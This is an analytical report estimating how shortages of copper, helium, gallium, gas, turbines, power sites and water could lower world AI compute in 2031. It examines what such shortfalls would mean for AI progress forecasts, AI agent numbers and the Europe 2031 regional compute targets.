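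AI data centres use large quantities of optical fibre, and germanium improves the fibre's core. A kilometre of fibre contains only a small fraction of a gram of germanium, so AI probably uses a small share of the supply, but the IEA lists germanium among the materials that are hard to replace.

AI's direct needs for rare earths are also modest. *The Global Energy and Emissions Footprint of AI Diffusion* mentions magnets in cooling fans and hard drives, both of which have alternatives. A ban that stopped production of lithography machines, which also contain strong magnets, would be more serious. Mines alone would not solve this problem, because announced projects outside the leading producer could mine nearly 50,000 tonnes of rare earths a year by 2035, but companies there could turn only about 18,000 tonnes into metals, alloys and magnets.

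High-purity quartz is a similar case. Manufacturers melt silicon in quartz crucibles, and much of the purest quartz comes from mines around one town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene shut those mines in September 2024, but they reopened within weeks and stocks covered the gap. A longer closure would be more dangerous, though synthetic quartz is available at a higher price. AI uses little of the supply, because solar manufacturers melt far more silicon than chipmakers do.

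### Natural gas as a fuel

If gas plants supplied all the electricity for the 340,000 MW of new AI capacity, they would burn 27 to 39 billion cubic feet of gas a day at a load factor of 50% to 70%. This is based on a calculation by Ansar and colleagues that one megawatt running continuously on an efficient gas plant needs 57 to 60 million cubic feet a year. The United States uses 90 to 100 billion cubic feet a day, and the world uses about 400 billion.

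Turbines would run short long before gas. If AI companies bought a quarter of new turbines, enough for 76 to 100 GW, the plants would burn 8 to 12 billion cubic feet of gas a day at a load factor of 70%, or 2% to 3% of world consumption. Ansar and colleagues cite a much lower industry estimate, that gas plants would need 2 billion more cubic feet a day to meet all projected growth in data-centre demand through 2030, but that would supply only about 12 GW of continuous power.

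A gas shortage could be hard to predict. American statistics count the fuel that data centres burn in their own turbines as industrial use, so it doesn't appear in utilities' figures.

The war interrupted supplies of natural gas as well as helium, because Ras Laffan is also the world's largest export site for liquefied natural gas. The United States, which produces more gas than any other country, can fuel its own data centres. Taiwan imports nearly all its gas, so its chip factories are more exposed. The growth in chip shipments through the third quarter suggests that TSMC kept its power supply. But a blockade of Taiwan would cut off fuel, helium and chip exports together, and could reduce the 2031 total more than any other interruption considered here.

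### Water

Evaporating a litre of water absorbs about two thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat. A data centre that got rid of all its heat this way would use about 1.5 litres for each kilowatt-hour of electricity. At a load factor of 70%, the new AI capacity would evaporate roughly 3 cubic kilometres of water a year. Power plants with cooling towers typically evaporate another 1 to 3 litres per kilowatt-hour, or 2 to 6 cubic kilometres a year if they supplied all the electricity.

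Chipmaking needs much less water. By Dylan Patel's figures, 80 GW of AI chips requires about 18 million processor and memory wafers. Even at a generous 10 tonnes of water per wafer, making them would use about 0.2 cubic kilometres.

People withdraw around 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water a year, so AI's total would be about 0.2%. But water is too heavy and cheap to ship far, so a large data centre can still strain a dry town's supply. Developers can avoid most of the direct use by cooling with air and closed loops, which takes more equipment and electricity. Solar and wind power would remove most of the rest. Water is therefore a reason to reject a site or change its design, and it adds to local opposition, but it will hardly affect the world's total AI compute.

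### Whether higher prices bring enough new supply

Economists usually answer fears of scarcity by arguing that higher prices make producers look for more supply and buyers use less. Some of the evidence supports this. China's gallium output rose about 24% in 2025. Six new helium operations opened in the United States that year, before the war made new supply more important. The IEA's projected copper shortfall for 2035 narrowed from about 30% to 25% as companies announced more mines.

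Critics reply that mines and gas fields take longer to develop than the period the projection covers. They are largely right about copper, and high prices do not always lead to investment. Mining Digital's *IEA* reports that investment in critical minerals has fallen 9%. High prices also do little to increase the supply of by-products, since companies don't open aluminium refineries to get gallium, and helium output depends largely on how much natural gas they process.

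However, AI companies can outbid other buyers within months, so the reply does not show that AI would run short. In 2026, for example, chipmakers kept their helium without waiting for new gas fields. Outbidding others would be hardest for copper, because in 2030 the path would use almost a quarter as much copper as mines produce today.

Ansar and colleagues find that only 35% to 50% of announced data-centre capacity gets power on schedule, and warn that copper producers who invest based on announcements could end up with a surplus.

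### Which materials could lower the 2031 total

| Material | AI's likely share of world supply on the path | Main suppliers | Most likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 10–17% of mine output, 2026–2031 | Chile, Congo and Peru; China for refining | Higher prices and slower grid expansion |
| Helium | under 10% | United States and Qatar | Interrupted chip production if several suppliers fail |
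| Gallium, germanium, rare earths | small | China | Delays for particular parts and machines |
| High-purity quartz | small | United States | Interrupted chip production if stocks run out |
| Natural gas | 2–3% with new turbines | United States, Russia, Iran and Qatar | Higher power prices, with a risk of outages in Taiwan |
| Water | about 0.2% | Local | Local shortages and rejected sites |

Supply interruptions matter more for 2031 than scarcity does, but a short one would have little effect on a stock built up over six years. The projection adds about 73 GW in 2029. If a crisis halved chip production for six months that year, the 2031 total would be about 18 GW lower, or 5% below the projected 373 GW. A full year at half output would lower it by about 37 GW, or 10%, though chipmakers might recover part of that later. The total would fall below 300 GW only if all AI chip production stopped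 for about a year.

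## What a shortfall would do to forecasts of AI progress

If power delays in the United States held the world to about 280 GW of AI compute in 2031 instead of 373, AI progress would slow by less than this gap suggests, because better chips and algorithms keep raising how much work each gigawatt can do. The shortfall would directly reduce the number of AI workers the world could run in 2031, but it would hardly affect forecasts of whether AI takes over AI research in 2027.

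### From gigawatts to effective compute

Forecasters usually connect hardware with AI progress through effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. If a new training method reaches the same result with half the calculations, effective compute doubles without any new chips. For a single developer:

effective compute = world capacity (GW) × computing power per GW × developer's share × algorithmic efficiency

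| Factor | Recent growth per year | Growth in 2031 on the path to 373 GW |
|---|---|---|
| World capacity | 2.2 times | 1.24 times |
| Computing power per gigawatt | 1.33 to 1.4 times | 1.4 times, if the trend holds |
| OpenAI's share of capacity | about 1.4 times in 2025 | unknown |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 3.5 times | 3.5 times, if the trend holds |

The figure for algorithms comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) and is very uncertain, with a 95% range from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year. Leaving out changes in its share of compute, a developer's effective compute now grows about tenfold a year and would still grow about sixfold a year in 2031.

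A shortage of chips or power mainly lowers the first factor, world capacity. The other three factors can make up for it to different degrees. OpenAI had about 6% of world capacity at the end of 2025, so it could offset a halving of the total by raising its share to 12%. That would leave less for its competitors, so raising share protects the leading developers' progress better than everyone else's.

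A developer can also move chips from customers to research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an illustrative company that uses 64% of its compute to make its models more capable and 19% to serve customers. If it stopped serving customers, it would have only 30% more compute for research and would lose the revenue that pays for its chips.

### How long a shortfall delays progress

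Suppose capacity falls short by a factor of k and effective compute grows g times a year. The developer reaches any given level of effective compute once growth has made up the missing factor, so g raised to the power of the delay equals k:

delay in years = ln(k) ÷ ln(g)

| Shortfall | g = 10 | g = 3 | g = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 GW instead of 373 GW (k = 1.33) | 1.5 months | 3 months | 15 months |
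| Half the capacity (k = 2) | 4 months | 8 months | 3 years |
| A third of the capacity (k = 3) | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |

At g = 10, chips and algorithms both improve as fast as they do now. At g = 3, algorithms do not improve, but computing power triples every year, as it did in 2025. At g = 1.25, only the number of gigawatts grows, at the rate Europe 2031 projects for 2031. A forecast that is three years early on gigawatts could therefore be only four months early on what AI can do.

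### Why the delay could be longer

The formula assumes that capacity falls behind once and then grows at the old rate. A lasting slowdown widens the gap every year. If the world's capacity in gigawatts grew by a factor of 1.1 a year instead of 2.2, and nothing else changed, effective compute would grow by a factor of 5 a year instead of 10. It would be half the forecast level after one year and 1/32 of it after five. Reaching the level forecast for year five would take a little over seven years.

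The formula also treats algorithmic progress as independent of hardware, though researchers need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and colleagues use a standard economic model of how research produces ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A<sup>1−β</sup> × E<sup>λ</sup>

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute available for experiments. The parameter β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. If E grows at a constant exponential rate, A's growth rate eventually settles at λ/β times that rate. One estimate of λ/β for OpenAI is about 0.95.

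With that value, permanently halving experiment compute would eventually leave algorithms about 1.9 times less efficient than they would have been. Training compute would also be halved, so effective compute would be almost four times lower. At g = 10, the delay would be seven months instead of four. This assumes compute is the only input to research. If researchers' labour has two thirds of the weight, as another estimate for OpenAI suggests, the delay would be just under five months.

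Some algorithms also work better at larger scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example, with invented numbers, of a method that reduces the compute needed for a small training run by a factor of 1.1 and for a very large one by a factor of 4. With less training compute, developers would miss part of that gain. Davidson expects the effect to be small over the few months between a company's measurements of its own progress. It could be larger if the shortfall lasted several years.

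### Task length under slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to the time horizon, the best-known measure of AI agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculates it by measuring how long tasks take a skilled person and finding the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. From 2019 to 2025 that length doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's research compute grew at almost the same rate.

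Compute and task length both grew at constant rates, so the model implies that their growth rates are proportional. If growth in compute halves, so does growth in task length. Adding the number of researchers as a separate input reduces the drop to about 45%.

The researchers tested one part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family comes in several sizes that its developer trained with nearly the same methods, so differences within a family mostly reflect compute. Models trained with ten times as much compute could complete tasks about 2.8 times as long. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation left after accounting for model family and benchmark.

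The gains levelled off for the largest models, possibly because Llama's developers trained every size on the same amount of text, which was too little for the biggest. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%. The researchers do not consider the test decisive, since it covers only two model families and some levelling off remains after the correction.

They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, reported by The Information, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, agents would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow years. If the returns to compute diminish, as the levelling off may indicate, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

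These delays are much longer than those in the table above because compute growth stays slower and algorithmic progress slows too. The same reasoning applies to world capacity. Suppose capacity grows from 66 GW at the end of 2026 to 175 GW rather than 300 GW at the end of 2030. The lower figure is near the middle of the range that the IEA's server forecast implies. If algorithmic efficiency keeps growing by a factor of 3.5 a year, the AI progress expected by the end of 2030 on the 300 GW path arrives about three and a half months late. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, the delay is about 11 months.

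Whitfill and colleagues' model also implies that AI progress would slow even if the world reached 373 GW. World computing power tripled in 2025 but would grow only by a factor of about 1.7 in 2031. For a developer with a constant share of that power, task length would then grow about half as fast as it did up to 2025. Anyone who cites Europe 2031's total in support of steady AI progress therefore has to assume that software or a growing share offsets the slower growth in computing power.

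These results warrant caution for two reasons. The model assumes that compute is the only limit on research, so it rules out by design a rapid acceleration driven by AI systems doing research. Also, according to *My picture of the present in AI*, METR's older set of tasks has become too easy to measure the 50% time horizon reliably.

### Longer lead times for large clusters

In 2025 Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that growth in compute would slow even if nothing physical ran out. Investors do not know whether AI will repay a thousandfold increase in spending, so they expand in stages and check the returns before paying for the next stage. Each stage requires larger projects than the last, which take longer to finish, so investors wait longer for the results.

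| Investment by one developer | What it has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Have a chip factory upgraded | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Have a new advanced chip factory built | 4–5 years |

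From these figures they estimate that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing 2.2 times a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, or around 2035 with the longer lead times.

Edelman and Ho's argument that longer lead times would delay progress is more convincing than their five-year estimate, which depends on how the lead times add up. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, slightly less than two tenfold steps, so the delay would be only about two years if each step added one year. They get five years by letting delays accumulate from one stage to the next. They also mention that lead times might grow by four months instead of eight per tenfold increase, which doesn't fit their main estimate of a year.

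GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, does not explicitly model the delays that arise when projects have to follow one another. Without those delays, the best course in the model is to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, a result Edelman and Ho call dubious. Because of this omission, they also expect the model to predict economic effects too early.

Spending on compute has not slowed so far. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Part of that growth came from renting existing capacity, such as Colossus 1. Renting takes far less time than building, but developers can do it only while others have chips to rent out.

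If OpenAI's compute stock took ten years to grow 67-fold instead of five, it would be about eight times smaller in 2030 than on the faster path. By the formula, this five-year slip would delay AI progress by about one year if chips and algorithms keep improving at their recent rates, or by up to two if the lack of compute also slows research. Edelman and Ho add that developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold each year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their stock.

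### How much software can make up for

Recent models have needed surprisingly little compute to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set benchmark records, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress.

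That amount of training needs only a tiny part of the world's capacity. If H100s reach 40% of their rated speed in practice, about 32,000 of them could do 10<sup>26</sup> operations in three months, using roughly 0.05 GW. Even if the world had only 150 GW in 2031, a shortage of power would not prevent anyone from training a model with this much compute.

Kaplan's data also show large gains from later stages of training. A model learns to predict text during pretraining, then practises tasks and gets rewarded for success during reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than o3, yet scored 137 to o3's 149. The two companies measured pretraining on different text and tested the models under different conditions, so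 only the broad pattern is reliable.

OpenAI's pretraining has sped up as well. METR estimates that since the start of 2026, OpenAI has been improving its models' text prediction 4 to 10 times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025. A surge in hardware cannot explain this, because the computing power of the chips sold worldwide kept growing about 2.5 times a year over the same months, in line with You's estimate for the period since 2024. The capabilities of OpenAI's models did not accelerate nearly as much, and researchers disagree about why.

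Gigawatts still matter, because the final training run is only a small part of the compute that goes into a model. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes a tenth of a developer's research compute and experiments take the rest. The efficient algorithms behind the 2026 Claude models came out of such experiments. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

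Better chips help too. Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while gigawatts grew about 2.2-fold, so each gigawatt could run about twice as many agents as before. Li expects this growth to slow. It came largely from newer chips with faster memory and better links, so a shortage of high-bandwidth memory would both reduce the number of new chips and hold back the improvement per gigawatt.

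### Forecasts of an intelligence explosion in 2027

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems do AI research, which rapidly accelerates their own improvement. The AI Futures Project regularly updates its forecast of when this might begin. The forecast's main milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, reached roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI systems.

In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. By November all the forecasters thought it was likely to happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

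The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

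Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. They then estimated the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Model runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
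| Trend in AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in AI's effect on research as its capabilities rise | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Trend in the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |

All of these dates come long before 2031. On the logistic curve to 373 GW, the world has about 91 GW at the end of 2027, a quarter of the final total. A shortfall in turbine or copper production in 2029 would come too late to affect a 2027 milestone.

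Even a serious shortage in 2027 would have a small effect. If the world added only half of the 38 GW that the curve requires that year, it would end the year with 72 GW instead of 91. At g = 10, that would delay progress by a little over one month, or by about two and a half months if the lack of compute slows research as much as Whitfill and colleagues' model implies. The methods in the table differ by more than a year.

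A much larger cut in research compute would slow AI progress even in 2027. Larsen and Dean, also of the AI Futures Project, propose that companies limit research on more capable AI to 15% of their compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Their illustrative company would cut this research from 64% of its compute to 15%, a factor of 4.3. The delay formula gives a similar delay of 10 to 15 months once it includes slower algorithmic progress. A physical shortage would need to remove about three quarters of the leading developers' compute to have the same effect.

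Compute may also have contributed more to the recent acceleration than METR's figures suggest. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. After allowing for this, AI's own share of the acceleration falls from 80% to under 50%. The argument uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

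software progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>

Labour here includes work by people and by AI. Halving research compute while labour stays the same slows progress by 27%, and 76% more labour would make up for it. Once AI does nearly all the research, labour also depends on chips, so halving total compute halves both labour and experiments and slows progress by half. Physical limits on compute would therefore matter more after AI has automated research than they do now.

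A shortfall would also matter more if the 2027 forecasts turn out to be too early. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and by July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected slower growth in training compute and in the number of researchers to delay it further, before counting any acceleration from AI. If an intelligence explosion had not begun by 2029, it would depend on whether the world could add 56 to 80 GW a year from 2028 to 2030, when shortages of power and memory are most likely.

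The same comparison shows that AI progress is only loosely linked to hardware. In mid-2026 the world had more computing power than Dean had forecast, but AI progress was behind the scenario's schedule.

### Forecasts of AI workers and their economic effects

Forecasts of the number of AI agents depend on the number of chips, because every running agent occupies part of a chip. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) starts from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027. It calculates how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips that memory could supply, then multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

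Running the most capable current models, these chips could supply as many working hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Agents can run day and night, so each one supplies about as many hours as four full-time employees. Li and Bye compare only hours, though agents may work much faster than people and the quality of their work varies.

A shortfall in chips would reduce the number of agents that could run by the same proportion. On the curve to 373 GW, the chips made from 2025 through 2027 would need about 77 GW, so each gigawatt would supply as many working hours as roughly 2 to 9 million employees. At that rate, 373 GW would supply the working hours of 0.7 to 3.4 billion people, and 280 GW those of 0.5 to 2.5 billion. Both ranges assume that every chip runs agents and that chips and models don't improve, so the numbers in 2031 could be very different. But at any given level of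 efficiency, 280 GW would still supply 25% fewer hours than 373 GW.

If the world had half the expected capacity, it would be able to run any given number of agents about nine months later than expected. This assumes that better chips continue to double the number of agents each gigawatt can run every year, and that total gigawatts grow 24% a year.

The choice of model affects how many AI agents could run much more than any likely shortage would. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, which needs less compute, Li and Bye's chips could run about 1.9 billion agents and supply the hours of 8 billion employees, 11 to 57 times as many as with the most capable models. If compute were scarce, companies could give simple work to models that use less of it and keep the most capable models for work that needs them.

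The economic loss would probably be smaller than the loss of agents, because when capacity is short, prices rise and customers give up the least valuable uses first. Halving the number of agents would remove less than half of their economic value, though the remaining customers would pay more.

Li and Bye's revenue estimates suggest that AI revenue could stay on trend despite a near-term chip shortage. If a fifth of the compute served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold annually. Half as many chips could therefore still support more revenue than that. But prices may fall, and developers would then need more chips to earn the same revenue.

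Li and Bye consider demand the main uncertainty. If companies cannot find enough work for hundreds of millions of agents, some chips will stand idle and a physical shortfall will cost the economy little. The evidence so far suggests that demand will be sufficient. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If that continues, every missing gigawatt will prevent work that customers would have paid for.

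## What a shortfall would do to conclusions about countries and regions

A shortfall in AI compute would have little effect on AI progress before 2028, but it could change which countries gain from building data centres, depending on which input is scarce. Europe 2031 is a useful example because its advice to European governments depends on its gigawatt figures.

### How Europe 2031 divides the world's compute

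Europe 2031 projects 373 GW of AI compute for 2031. It assigns roughly 255 GW (just under 70%) to the United States, 56 GW (15%) to China, 21 GW (slightly above 5%) to Europe and 41 GW (about 11%) to everyone else. In the scenario, compute becomes so scarce by 2029 that the US government rations the best AI models by country, and American cloud companies halve the compute they allocate to most of Europe.

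To avoid this, Europe 2031 recommends bringing "tens of gigawatts" to Europe through special economic zones and faster permits. American companies would help build the data centres, provided they operate under European law and guarantee access to their best models. In the more ambitious alternative, Europe has 56 GW by 2031, or 15% of the world's compute.

Others have since adopted the 15% target and moved it forward to 2030. They include a group with the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager, according to *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (Stanciuc, 2026). In November, *Commissione UE punta al 15% di capacità di calcolo al 2030* (Cuomo, 2026) reported the same target as a European Commission plan.

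Europe 2031's key premise is that factories already make nearly as many AI chips as they can, so a data centre built in Europe is one not built elsewhere. Co-author Alex Petropoulos argues that the world will build only a limited number of data centres each year and that the question is how many should be in the United States, according to ARY News' *Europe's viral doomsday scenario explained*.

In the 15% alternative, the world total therefore stays at 373 GW. The United States' share falls by about 9 percentage points, China's by 1.5 and other countries' by a little. Together these losses slightly exceed Europe's gain of 9.4 points, probably because the loss figures come from an earlier draft of Europe 2031, which had Europe starting from 17.5 GW instead of 21 GW.

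A footnote contains a possible exception. Data centres might come online faster if European sites could get power sooner than others. According to the footnote, the size of this effect is uncertain, and it might not even be positive, because some companies might choose Europe for political reasons despite a longer wait.

### Different evidence for Europe and for the world

The world total comes from chip production, but the European total comes from a database of existing and announced AI data centres of at least 10 MW. The European estimate assumes that developers will build most of them. This gives about 2 GW at the end of 2026 and almost 21 GW in 2031, with 37% in France and 9% each in Norway and Germany.

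Many announced projects will be late or fail. Ansar and colleagues found that about 35% to 50% of announced capacity gets power on schedule. If the same share of the remaining 19 GW opened by 2031, Europe would have 9 to 12 GW, or 2% to 3% of the projected world total.

Europe's projected share peaks at 8% in 2028 and then falls, possibly because companies have not yet announced many of the sites they will open in 2030 and 2031. On the logistic curve to 373 GW, Europe would have about 12 GW in 2028. It would add 5 GW a year in 2027 and 2028 but only 3 GW a year after that.

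The paper acknowledges both problems and says they should partly cancel out. But a few projects can still change the result substantially. The European total rose by about 3.5 GW between the draft and the published version, and France accounts for all of the increase.

Europe 2031 forecasts 41 GW for the rest of the world, but the large announced projects it lists, in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, total almost 24 GW. The sources it links to show that some of the 24 GW is based on memoranda of understanding, including 1 GW in Saudi Arabia and 1 GW in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh.

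The draft got its 255 GW for the United States by subtracting the other regions' shares from the world total, not by counting American sites. It took that total from the AI Futures Project, which divided it very differently. The project gave the United States 84% and China 16% by the end of the decade, leaving almost nothing for Europe.

The shares also mix ownership with location. China's current share counts chips that Chinese companies own, while Europe's counts data centres in Europe, whoever owns them. An American company's data centre in Portugal counts as European, so a larger European share does not necessarily mean that Europeans control more compute.

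### If sites with power are scarcer than chips

The United States starts with about 23 GW and would need to add more than 230 GW to reach 255 GW. If it kept building at the rate Goldman Sachs expects for 2027, it would add 137 to 166 GW of AI capacity and reach 160 to 190 GW. The remaining 65 to 95 GW of chips would need sites elsewhere. If no other country had room for them, the world would reach only about 280 to 310 GW.

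New European sites would then add to the world total:

increase in world total = the smaller of (new sites, chips without a site)

At 280 GW, 93 GW of chips would have no site. Raising Europe's capacity from 21 to 56 GW would use 35 GW of those chips without taking any from other countries. The table compares this with the two cases in Europe 2031. The second case's losses are scaled down to match Europe's gain here.

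| | Chips scarce, default | Chips scarce, Europe at 56 GW | American sites scarce | American sites scarce, Europe at 56 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 255 GW (68%) | 225 GW (60%) | 162 GW (58%) | 162 GW (51%) |
| China | 56 GW (15%) | 51 GW (14%) | 56 GW (20%) | 56 GW (18%) |
| Europe | 21 GW (6%) | 56 GW (15%) | 21 GW (8%) | 56 GW (18%) |
| Others | 41 GW (11%) | 41 GW (11%) | 41 GW (15%) | 41 GW (13%) |
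| World | 373 GW | 373 GW | 280 GW | 315 GW |

When American sites are scarce, Europe needs only about 46 GW for a 15% share, because the world total is smaller.

Whether growth in one region limits growth in another depends on why sites are scarce. Grid connections, permits and local consent are tied to a place, so a new connection in Sweden doesn't leave fewer for Virginia. Gas turbines and transformers are sold on a world market, so if they are the scarcest input, each one that goes to Europe leaves one fewer for places like Texas.

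Europe would also need to provide power sooner than the United States, and the evidence that it could is weak. Most of Europe's data centres are around Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, and the IEA notes that local grids near cities are often strained. An EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026), but many new grid connections take longer than that.

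Europe 2031 projects that most of the extra capacity will open in 2030 and 2031. Adding 35 GW in two years would mean more than 17 GW a year on top of the default plans. By comparison, Goldman Sachs expects the United States to add 13.6 GW of data centres of all kinds in 2026. CFG's *AI data centres in Europe* cites a McKinsey forecast that European data centres of all kinds will reach 35 GW of IT power by 2030. That is about 49 GW of facility power, less than the 56 GW that Europe would need for AI alone in 2031.

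The paper's best answer is that some old industrial sites in countries such as Germany and Poland already have gigawatt-scale grid connections. It also cites Nordic hydropower, French nuclear power and Iberian solar power. These could make the first several gigawatts fairly quick to build, but probably not all 35. If Europe managed an extra 10 GW, the world total would rise from 280 to 290 GW.

China could probably power all 93 GW of the chips that lack a site. It would then have about 149 GW, or 40% of the 373 GW total, but American export rules are an obstacle. Chipmakers with unsold stock would have a stronger reason to lobby against those rules. Even without these chips, China's share in the table rises from 15% to 20% because the United States falls short. China's share of computing power rises less, from about 7% to 9%, because Chinese chips do less work per gigawatt.

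### If a material or machine is scarcest

A shortage of a material could give its main supplier bargaining power even if it hardly changed each region's share of AI compute. Suppose China stopped exporting gallium and rare earths, and this halved AI chip production elsewhere for all of 2029. If China had been due to make 15% of that year's 73 GW, the world would lose about 31 GW. China's share of the 2031 total would rise only from 15% to 16%.

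But at long-term prices of $10 to $20 billion a year per gigawatt, the missing chips would have earned $310 to $620 billion a year. A government that can cause such a large loss by withholding materials as cheap as gallium can demand a lot in return for supplying them, though only until buyers find other suppliers.

Helium would give the United States similar leverage. The country produced 43% of the world's supply in 2025, or 64% of the supply outside Qatar. In a severe shortage, Washington could ask Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers to serve American customers first. Europe is not a large supplier of helium or gallium, so neither shortage would help it.

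Europe controls one bottleneck in making AI chips, ASML's EUV machines. Stanciuc reports that the group with Aghion and Vestager wants willing European countries to use ASML as leverage. At Dylan Patel's rate of 3.5 machines per gigawatt, the roughly 110 machines planned for 2028 could make 31 GW of AI chips a year if they made nothing else, or about 15 GW if just under half of their capacity went to AI. Withholding the machines would be a serious threat while chips are scarce, but the United States could retaliate by cutting off their light source, which comes from San Diego.

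If the world could power only 280 GW, chip factories would already have spare capacity, so losing a year's new machines would reduce AI compute much less. ASML therefore gives Europe the most leverage when chips are scarce, while European sites matter most when power is scarce. Europe 2031 treats the two as parts of one strategy, but they are better seen as protection against different shortages.

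### Energy and climate goals

Frederike Kaltheuner argues that the build-out would set back Europe's climate goals unless it came with an equal amount of new renewable power and storage. Companies would also expect tax breaks, looser environmental rules and guaranteed electricity, because Europe is behind its competitors on power prices, grid access and permits.

Daan Juijn, who also co-wrote Europe 2031, largely concedes the point about climate. He says in Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* that he would ideally want European-owned data centres that run on sustainable power, but considers this "just not feasible anymore". *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), from Aghion and Vestager's group, leaves AI's environmental impact out of its scope.

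The extra 35 GW would use 150 to 215 TWh a year at a load factor of 50% to 70%. If efficient gas plants supplied all of this electricity, they would emit roughly 55 to 80 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or about 2% to 3% of the EU's current emissions. If chips are scarce, the same chips would otherwise run elsewhere, often also on gas, so Europe would miss its targets by more but world emissions might hardly change. If sites are scarce, most of these emissions would add to the world total.

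A lower world total would also reduce the gigawatts needed to meet the 15% target. Europe 2031's path reaches 300 GW in 2030, and 15% of that is 45 GW. If the world had only 175 GW, in line with the IEA's server forecast, 15% would be 26 GW. The electricity needed would fall from 200–275 TWh a year to 115–160 TWh.

A shortfall would weaken the energy objection, because Kaltheuner's estimate of 480 TWh for 2031 depends on the high world total. It would strengthen the financial objection if governments had already committed to the larger figure. Max von Thun's critique of Europe 2031 opens with a fictional Europe that has borrowed hundreds of billions of euros to subsidise data centres, many of them idle after an AI crash.

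### Dependence on American companies

Von Thun mainly objects that American cloud companies already control 70% of Europe's computing infrastructure, and that more of their data centres would make it easier for Washington to cut off Europe's access to compute. Kaltheuner finds the same problem in the scenario, where the United States halves Europe's compute allocation by executive decision. A guarantee of access would be worth little if Washington could do that.

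Juijn replies that few European companies can build data centres at the necessary scale. He argues in Schaefer (2026), *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, that in the worst case Europe could cut the power to American-owned data centres, but only if they stood on European soil. With 56 GW in Europe, that threat would cover 15% of the world's compute instead of 6%. Carrying it out would also hurt European companies, which would depend on many of the same machines. In the same article, Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe says the plan would create a false sense of security and recommends investing in lithography, chip packaging and specialised models.

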